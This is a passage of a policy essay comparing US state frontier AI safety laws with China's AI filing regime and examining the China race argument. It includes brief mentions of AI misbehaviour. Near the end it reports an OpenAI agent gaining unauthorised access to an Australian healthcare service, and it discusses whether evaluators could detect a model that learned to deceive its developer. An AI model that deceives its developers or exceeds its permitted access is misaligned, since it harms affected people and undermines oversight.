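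Congress did not adopt the moratorium. By December it had rejected preemption twice, according to an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025).

### Jensen Huang's remarks to the Financial Times

In November 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race". In its own paraphrase, the newspaper attributed his prediction partly to "looser regulations" in China. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025) reproduces the newspaper's direct quotations, in which Huang complained of Western "cynicism" and of US state proposals that could produce "50 new regulations". He said of China that "power is free", a reference to energy subsidies.

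Huang was therefore comparing American regulation with Chinese electricity prices. His quoted remarks don't describe Chinese regulation at all.

Huang softened the prediction within hours, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) also notes his commercial interest. The US government would not let Nvidia sell its most advanced chips in China, a market he valued at $50 billion, and he had argued that American companies should be able to compete there.

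### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 after failing to get preemption through Congress. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), refers to a race with "adversaries" but does not name China or any foreign rule.

The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. It did not repeal any state law. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its proposals that preemption would require an act of Congress.

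Trump talked more about China at the signing. His remark about a single place for approvals appears in *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*, he also said that China was unified because "they have one vote", President Xi's. News From The States reports his view that Xi did not face the restraints that come with 50 state governments.

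Trump then said that American investment would be impossible if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states". He may have been thinking partly of data centres, which do need permits. But for AI models, he was attributing to the states a power that China's regulator has and they lack, since none of the three frontier laws requires approval for a model.

### Trump and Sacks in 2026

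David Sacks warned in June 2026 that overregulation could cause America to lose a lead of six to nine months in the AI race with China, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). Sacks, a venture capitalist, led Trump's AI policy in 2025 and still advised him in 2026.

Meanwhile, the administration was starting to check models itself. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. WTOP's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026) reports that he had postponed an earlier signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in AI.

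Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline worldwide. Five Democratic senators then used the race argument against the White House, writing that unpredictable federal decisions would push customers toward Chinese models. But a Georgetown University researcher said customers choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

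The argument returned in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers endorsed a coordinated slowdown. Trump conceded that some regulation was needed but said he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He then wrote online that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that China would benefit most from a slowdown (*Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026).

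Sacks wanted to discipline developers through product liability rather than an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). His objection to an approval regime applies much more to China's filing system than to SB 53.

| Date | Statement | China's role in the argument | China's AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OpenAI's proposals | Gains from American state laws | Absent |
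| May 2025 | Thierer's testimony | The rival | Absent |
| November 2025 | Huang's remarks | Has cheap power | Absent from the quoted words, though the newspaper called them looser |
| December 2025 | Text of the executive order | Not named | Absent |
| December 2025 | Trump at the signing | Has one place for approvals | Mentioned, and roughly correct |
| September 2026 | Trump on a slowdown | Would be the main winner | Absent from the quoted words |

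### Does China regulate less?

The claim that China regulates less is false for public chatbots, because Chinese officials test a developer's own chatbot before launch and can keep it offline, whereas California only requires documents.

The claim is stronger for the most capable models, because China's published tests do not cover autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control, and a developer can post a model's weights without a mandatory safety test.

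OpenAI made a narrower and more convincing argument, that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer both offer a frontier model to a bank in Brazil. The Chinese developer needs no filing in China for a service it sells only abroad. The American developer must publish a transparency report, and California can sue it for breaking its own safety framework. If the Chinese developer also sold the model in California, SB 53 would cover it too, but the state might never collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

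The Chinese developer could therefore face fewer enforceable duties abroad, however strict the CAC is at home. But in this example, the American developer's extra burden is a report and the risk of a fine, and neither stops it from launching in Brazil the day the model is ready.

### One rulebook against fifty

Trump's description of China as having one place for approvals is simplified but fair. The national CAC issues the filing number. A company normally deals with only one provincial office, though that office can add its own tests and demands. A company that wants to license its model abroad also has to deal with the commerce ministry.

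Counting offices also gives little information about their powers. One office that can refuse a launch may be a bigger obstacle than three that only receive reports.

The American figure of fifty is mostly a forecast. At the signing in December 2025, Sacks said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed over 100. Hendrix calls that count disputed. Many state AI laws cover narrow subjects, such as deepfakes in elections or the government's own use of AI, and have little to do with training a frontier model. According to a report carried by ClickOrlando, only four states had passed laws setting some AI rules across the private sector. Three states now have frontier laws, with definitions that match almost word for word.

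Opponents had a stronger case when Trump signed the order. Eight days later, New York's governor signed a frontier law that differed considerably from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine explained at the time that New York's law covered companies based on their training spending, while California's heavier duties depended on revenue. New York's law also covered some smaller models if a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model (training them to reproduce its abilities). It exempted academic research at universities, for which California has no broad exemption. One state's law could therefore have covered a company that the other's did not. Amendments in March 2026 removed most of these differences, but Illinois then created a new one by requiring a yearly audit.

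Even identical laws create some extra work. A large frontier developer that reports on its internal use of models every three months will owe four summaries a year to each of the three states, or 12 in all. If all fifty states copied the rule, the developer would owe 200 a year. Most of those would be copies of the same document, so the extra work would be a nuisance for a company with $500 million in revenue.

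The three existing laws differ mainly in their deadlines, filings and audits, so a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Contradictory laws would be much worse, because a developer could not comply with both if one state required it to publish details of its safeguards and another required it to keep them secret.

Opponents who make the patchwork argument also tend to focus on the wrong companies. Thierer described an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing hundreds of legal definitions, and the executive order says that differing state rules are particularly hard on start-ups. The frontier laws' thresholds exempt most small companies, so this objection has little bearing on them, though it may be a good one against state laws on hiring software or chatbots.

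### Does Beijing's support cancel out its rules?

Another argument is that China's rules, though strict, do not hinder companies the state subsidises and directs, while American companies face courts and fines. Neither OpenAI nor Huang made the whole argument, but OpenAI stressed Beijing's ability to marshal resources and Huang stressed China's cheap electricity. In an academic version of the argument, Zhang adds that Chinese officials with a stake in the industry enforce their rules leniently.

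China does subsidize AI. It has increased subsidies that cut the energy bills of some large data centres by up to half, according to Financial Times reporting carried by Reuters and cited in Market Realist's *Nvidia CEO says China ‘will win’ AI race with US*. City governments also provide computing vouchers, and Shenzhen offers payments for registered algorithms.

It is harder to show that this support offsets the burden of the rules. For example, if a start-up spends 1 million yuan a month, Shenzhen's largest payment for an algorithm would cover only one month of a wait that can last two to seven months.

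Money also does not make up for the months a company loses waiting for its filing number. If state backing shortened the wait, companies with government investors should get their numbers sooner than similar companies without such investors. Researchers would need application dates to check this, and the CAC doesn't publish them.

They would also need to know whether officials punish favoured companies less for the same offence. Officials warned ByteDance and ordered it to correct its labelling, while the founder of Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution. But the Alien Chat case concerns pornographic content, so the difference in treatment may have nothing to do with political favour.

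Some of the support offsets problems unrelated to AI regulation. Huang says the energy subsidies encourage Chinese companies to use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. Cheap electricity helps less when chips are scarce, and *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports an estimate that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. State direction can also hurt a company, as when Beijing ordered Manus and Meta to cancel their deal.

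Opponents of state AI laws disagree about the role liability should play. OpenAI asked for protection from it, while Thierer pointed to product defect law as an existing safeguard and Sacks wanted to rely more on product liability. If lawsuits are what slow American companies down, Sacks's approach would preserve that burden, and removing SB 53 would do little to reduce it.

Opponents have themselves cited much longer delays from other causes. Huang said an American data centre takes about three years to build (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct*). OpenAI wrote that a power line can take ten years or more, and that federal security clearance for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards. If state support gives China its advantage, faster permits and cheaper power would address that advantage more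 directly than repealing a disclosure law.

### The objection to where American law is heading

Opponents have a better argument about the rules that could follow SB 53 than about the law's burden today. They can argue that a state that starts with disclosure will add audits and eventually require permission, while other states do the same in their own ways. A company planning a model for 2028 has to guess what the rules will be when the model is ready.

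The legislatures of California and New York both passed stricter bills before settling for disclosure requirements. Illinois added mandatory audits within a year of SB 53's enactment, and California's governor has since asked for recommendations on mandatory verification.

China's history would strengthen the opponents' argument, because a simple registration duty there grew into something close to a licence within about two years. OpenAI, Thierer and the executive order all leave this history out.

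An American approval system of that kind could affect the race with China. If every new frontier model had to wait two months for approval, the average that Beijing reports for its filings, the delay would use up two-thirds of the roughly three-month lead over open Chinese models that Raschka measured in December 2026. If the rule also covered downloads and foreign sales, as SB 53 does, it would apply to releases that China's filing system does not cover.

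The comparison with China has limits, though. The CAC could add tests without a new law because companies depend on its goodwill and have little prospect of challenging it. A Californian agency that tried to block a model without legal authority would probably be sued within days. California and New York have also retreated before, as neither SB 1047 nor New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases took effect.

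The objection is also a clearer argument for a single national law than for light regulation. A moratorium would stop states from contradicting one another, but it would leave frontier models to general laws not written for them. Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" national standard in his order, but nearly a year later Congress had not passed one. A federal standard would not necessarily be lighter than SB 53, since the administration's own review of new models, though voluntary, can already add as much as a month before a release.

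## How have supporters of AI safety laws used or ignored China's rules?

Supporters of AI safety laws have pointed to China's rules since 2023, mostly to argue that America can regulate AI without letting China take the lead. Some claim only that Chinese developers already carry a heavier regulatory burden than American ones. A few come close to claiming that such a burden is harmless or even desirable. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 do not mention China.

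### Warner's warning

In June 2023 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said that China was "very much ahead of the game" on AI rules and had overtaken even Europe (Nghiem, 2023, *Senator Calls for Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). He was right about the timing, since China had two binding sets of AI rules in force and a third in draft, while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft and Congress had passed nothing comparable.

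Warner worried about influence and did not discuss the burden on Chinese companies. He described an "enormous technology competition" with China and wanted the United States to write a common framework with the European Union, Britain and Japan. That month he also co-sponsored a bill to create an agency for American competitiveness in technology. He saw no conflict between regulating AI and trying to win that competition.

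His argument has become more common as China has taken a larger role in AI diplomacy. In a July 2026 radio report carried by KEDM (2026), Lee Tiedrich warned that if the United States did not lead in developing standards for evaluating AI, "somebody else is going to do it". The reporter added that China was trying to take that role. A magazine article from the following month, *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), discusses the three state laws alongside China's surge of regulation and suggests that Washington's retreat had left China as the default steward of the technology.

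This is a reason for America to write international standards, but only a weak reason for SB 53. Other countries could adopt an American test for dangerous capabilities whether or not California requires transparency reports, and California cannot negotiate for the United States.

### Toner, Xiao and Ding's reply to the race argument

The same month, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) used China's rules to answer the race argument in a Foreign Affairs article, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They were responding to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had told the Senate in May that regulation might slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". They also quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". But China's crackdown on its technology companies that year cost them $1 trillion in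 market value, according to *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 article in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks.

Toner and her two co-authors gave several reasons for thinking the fear was exaggerated. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's language models were at least two or three years behind. Chinese laboratories relied heavily on reworking research published abroad, and they also needed American chips. Of the Chinese models whose chips could be identified, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones.

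Censorship also held back Chinese AI companies. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers had only crude ways of controlling what a model said, so a company that feared punishment had to make its chatbot less useful. China's regulations made this harder by requiring providers to "dispel rumors" that people spread with their products.

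The paper concluded that China was not about to surge ahead even if new rules slowed American companies, and that regulation was the area of AI where the United States most risked falling behind.

Some of this is now out of date.

| What the authors wrote in June 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese language models trail by years, not months | Overtaken. The best open Chinese model is about three months behind the best public closed models |
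| Censorship makes it hard to build a chatbot that is both safe for its developer and useful | Partly overtaken. The CAC has accepted 1,245 services, though some companies still need several rounds of retraining |
| Draft rules would make developers verify that training data and output are true | Overtaken a month later, when the final Interim Measures softened the requirement |
| Chinese laboratories are short of advanced computing power | Still largely true |
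| Chinese developers face stricter rules than American ones | Still true for public chatbots |

The first line was a judgment about 2023, with the caveat that Chinese AI might "turn a corner". It did so sooner than most people in Washington expected, with DeepSeek's release in January 2025. American Affairs, a policy journal, now treats it as conventional wisdom that China is America's only peer competitor in AI.

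The point about computing power has held up better. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, American companies have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have about 10%, and this lead has replaced the models themselves as America's main advantage.

With a two-year lead over China, America could have passed a law that delayed its developers by a few months and still stayed ahead. The lead is now about three months, which such a delay could erase, so supporters rely more on the claim that Chinese developers have the heavier compliance burden.

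That claim is in tension with the rest of the 2023 article, which described China's approach as so heavy-handed that it could become "a real impediment". This concedes to the article's opponents that regulation can hold a country back. The article avoided the contradiction by distinguishing careful regulation from China's approach. But Chinese developers then caught up under rules like those it had criticised, although the final version was milder than the draft.

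Supporters could use this to make a better argument that SB 53 does not help China gain on the United States. If AI rules slow developers down, China's heavier rules should slow Chinese developers more, and if they don't, SB 53 does not hold American developers back.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that both countries' rules apply to the same activities. China's filing requirement delays the release of public chatbots in China, but not the training of a model, its use inside the company or its sale abroad. An American law that delayed frontier models themselves could therefore put America at a disadvantage even if the Chinese paperwork were heavier. The argument works fairly well for SB 53, which doesn't make developers wait for government approval, and much less well for a law that does.

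### From "it exists" to "copy it"

In 2024, the year of the fight over California's SB 1047, ChinaTalk published an article by Bit Wise on the Chinese registry. It was titled *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, but the text never mentions the bill. SB 1047 was concerned with disasters, while everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the Chinese tests to focus on content.

Still, the article described how the Chinese procedure works in practice, which had been missing from the debate. It also pointed out, in a sentence both sides of the American debate can use, that a licence would give the state a stronger tool for social control today, and potentially "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks".

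*Where the US and China Can Find Common Ground on AI*, a September 2024 Advisor Perspectives column, comes closer to the strong claim. It suggests that American regulators could "take a leaf out of China's playbook". It says that Chinese regulators demanded stringent safety tests but dropped some of the most daunting requirements after companies objected, while the lack of federal rules left American business leaders uncertain.

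The column mentions that the tests check for socialist values, but it does not consider the burden this places on developers. It also overstates the certainty of the Chinese procedure, which was changing constantly at the time.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues more narrowly that the European Union and China show such regulation to be "practicable", though every country should write rules for its own circumstances. China's example does support this, since companies have complied with its AI rules and the industry has survived, but it doesn't show that compliance is inexpensive.

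The Navigating AI Risks article recommended guardrails even if they stifled innovation, because the dangers were serious and the American lead looked large enough to allow for some delay. This argument did not depend on Chinese rules being harmless. The article quoted the journalist Ezra Klein, who thought China "perfectly willing to cripple the development of general A.I." for the sake of systems that served the state. Its reassurance about the American lead has held up about as well as Toner, Xiao and Ding's.

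It also overstated China's audit requirements. A footnote says that China already required algorithmic audits, or at least reporting and transparency. China did require reporting, but companies assessed their own algorithms, which is much weaker than an independent audit.

### Carr's "China-shaped hole"

The argument revived in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei proposed three steps:

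1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Madeline Carr's article *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (2026), first published by The Conversation, objects that Amodei's account has a "China-shaped hole" in it. It says that he casts China as the difficult last participant in a system that America and its allies must create first, although China already has an extensive one. The article lists functions that Americans now urge and China already has: evaluation, company accountability, risk classification, filing, technical standards and government oversight.

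The list is accurate for filing, technical standards and government oversight of public services. It is less convincing for the dangers that prompted Amodei's essay, because Carr relies there on the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is only guidance. In support, the article cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis that describes the framework as a way to advance safety without heavy-handed intervention. That analysis dates from October 2025, almost a year before version 3.0, and suggests a light touch rather than a binding system.

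Carr concedes that China's procedures are not identical to Amodei's embedded evaluators but says they perform some of the same functions. The overlap is small, because an embedded evaluator would check how a company trains its models and whether it keeps its safety promises, while a Chinese official with a test account mainly sees how a finished chatbot answers questions. The evaluator would have some chance of finding out that a model had learned during training to deceive its developer, but the official would be very unlikely to.

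Carr says that other countries should not copy China's rules and accepts that the United States may prefer a market-led system. But Carr objects that other countries then suffer the consequences of American failures, as when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian healthcare service.

### What Amodei wrote about China

The plan in Amodei's September essay does not describe any Chinese domestic rule, so Carr's criticism has a basis. But Amodei wrote that the steps do not have to come strictly in order, so China's place at the end matters less than Carr suggests.

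According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He also predicts that those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risk of building AI that does not do what its developers intend.

Someone who makes that prediction should say what Chinese law requires, because a rule that held back Chinese developers would give American ones more time. Amodei leaves this out, but including it would have changed his estimate of the available time little, because the Interim Measures exempt models that stay inside a company and the published Chinese tests do not check for loss of control. It might have softened the contrast between careful American companies and reckless Chinese ones, since some Chinese developers have also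 promised safety tests.

Amodei discusses China again at the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November. He supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping American export controls, welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) observes that the essay rarely mentions international coordination and considers this a mistake, because making AI safe may take many years of slower progress and America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

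Anthropic supported all three state laws, but it has reason not to dwell on China's rules because it also campaigns for tighter limits on China's access to American chips. In its scenarios for 2028, it urges America not to "make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Describing China as an experienced regulator would not help that campaign, although Anthropic could do both without contradicting itself.

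### The silence in the state laws

None of the 16 legislative findings that open SB 53 mentions China, the AI race or any foreign law, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The first is that California leads the world in AI innovation, and later ones cover transparency, whistleblowers, incident reports and the possible dangers of advanced models. The act mentions national security mainly as a reason for withholding information.

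Illinois looks similar. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Governor JB Pritzker, both sponsors, OpenAI and a campaigner, and none of them mentions China. Pritzker blamed Congress for failing to act. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, cited American precedents, saying that government had built safeguards around cars, electricity and air travel without banning them.

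The companies did not need the comparison with China either. In March 2025, OpenAI cited the race with China to argue for relief from state rules, but a year later it told an Illinois senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could lead in developing "aligned frameworks". The industry group TechNet did object to the bill's audits, saying auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards. The bill passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate.

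A signing ceremony and a list of findings are a small part of any legislative debate, so members may well have discussed China in committee. Still, state legislators have good reasons not to mention China. Supporters of SB 53 could say that large companies were already doing most of what the bill required, which answers complaints about burden more directly than anything in Chinese law. Praising a Chinese procedure would also have made the bill easier to attack. The American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, had already paid for advertisements calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

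That article is an example of supporters' silence about China's rules. It criticizes the race argument at length and quotes Toner's warning against letting a "groundless sense of anxiety" decide American policy, but it leaves out the other half of Toner's case, that Chinese developers already faced stricter rules.

### Is a censorship rule any precedent for a safety law?

China's rules exist largely to protect the Communist Party, so opponents of AI safety laws can object that a democracy can learn nothing about safety from them. War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, writes that the Party's political preferences are built into Chinese AI governance, and the filing tests support this. An American law that required chatbots to give approved answers about politics would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

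The purpose of a rule does not matter for the modest claim, though, because that claim is only about who has less to do before a launch. A Chinese company that spent six weeks retraining a chatbot because officials disliked its answers about Xi Jinping would be delayed as long as a company that spent six weeks training its model to refuse to explain nerve agents.

The objection is much stronger against anyone who wants to copy the Chinese system. Supporters have an answer in Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, a spring 2023 paper whose title sums up its advice. The paper accepts that Beijing can regulate quickly and secretly in line with Xi's ideas of right and wrong, but argues that America should compete by regulating AI effectively in its own way. On this view, a government could keep the test before launch but replace the political questions with ones about weapons or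 cyberattacks.

That exchange would be harder than it sounds, because questions and answers cannot show what a model can do. Even in a proper capabilities test, a model may fail a task only because the testers did not try hard enough. China's experience shows that a state can make developers wait for a test and that many of them will pass it, but it provides little evidence that a state can run a good test for catastrophic risk.

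### Could officials open the gate for favoured companies?

A second objection is that officials can use their discretion to speed up a launch as well as delay it, so the written requirements may be a poor guide to the burden on a national champion. If DeepSeek could pass in three weeks while an unknown start-up waited seven months, the average would greatly overstate the delay for DeepSeek, which is the company that competes with OpenAI.

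The CAC's published figures cannot rule this out, and Bit Wise's findings make it plausible. Officials seem to stay in contact with AI providers after a launch, much as they do with social media platforms, so a well-connected company has many chances to ask for help.

The objection weakens the modest claim for the companies that matter most to the race. Supporters can reply that large companies also get into trouble, as ByteDance did over its labels in April 2026. But ByteDance's size makes it an obvious target for a labelling campaign, and a warning about labels does not show how long its filings took.

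The comparison with China's rules is not a reason to repeal SB 53, because the act does not let officials decide whether a model can be released. The federal government used that kind of discretion in June 2026, when it kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Opponents who dislike such discretion have more reason to complain about that episode than about SB 53's duty to publish a report.

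### Does the comparison lead to licensing?

The comparison with China can also support stricter rules than the people who use it want. An opponent may ask why supporters would stop at disclosure if China's approval step has done no harm. Those who defend SB 53 as a modest transparency law would rather not answer that question, because they chose a law without an approval step.

Other supporters of AI safety laws now want outsiders to help decide whether an AI system can be released. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) says that Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for governments to have the authority to keep some AI systems off the market. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei no longer considered transparency laws such as SB 53 sufficient after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could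 do. In Illinois, Scott Wisor of the campaign group Secure AI told Dougherty that the next step would be outside judgments on when a model is ready for release.

Amodei's proposal resembles China's filing in giving the state a veto, but not in much else.

| | SB 53 | Amodei's proposal of June 2026 | China's generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Frontier models | Powerful models above a computing threshold | Public services, whatever the size of the model |
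| Who tests | The developer, under its own framework | Qualified outside assessors | The developer, then officials |
| Main subject of the tests | Catastrophic risk | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | Content |
| Can the state block a release? | No | Yes | Yes |

Supporters of a veto like Amodei's cannot cite China as evidence that it would be harmless, because his veto would apply to frontier models themselves, while China's filing requirement applies only to services offered to the public within China.

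Chinese companies need permission to launch a chatbot. A supporter of AI safety laws can argue that publishing a report is a light duty by comparison and still oppose requiring permission in America. The case for requiring permission has to rest on how dangerous the models are and whether assessors can detect those dangers in time.
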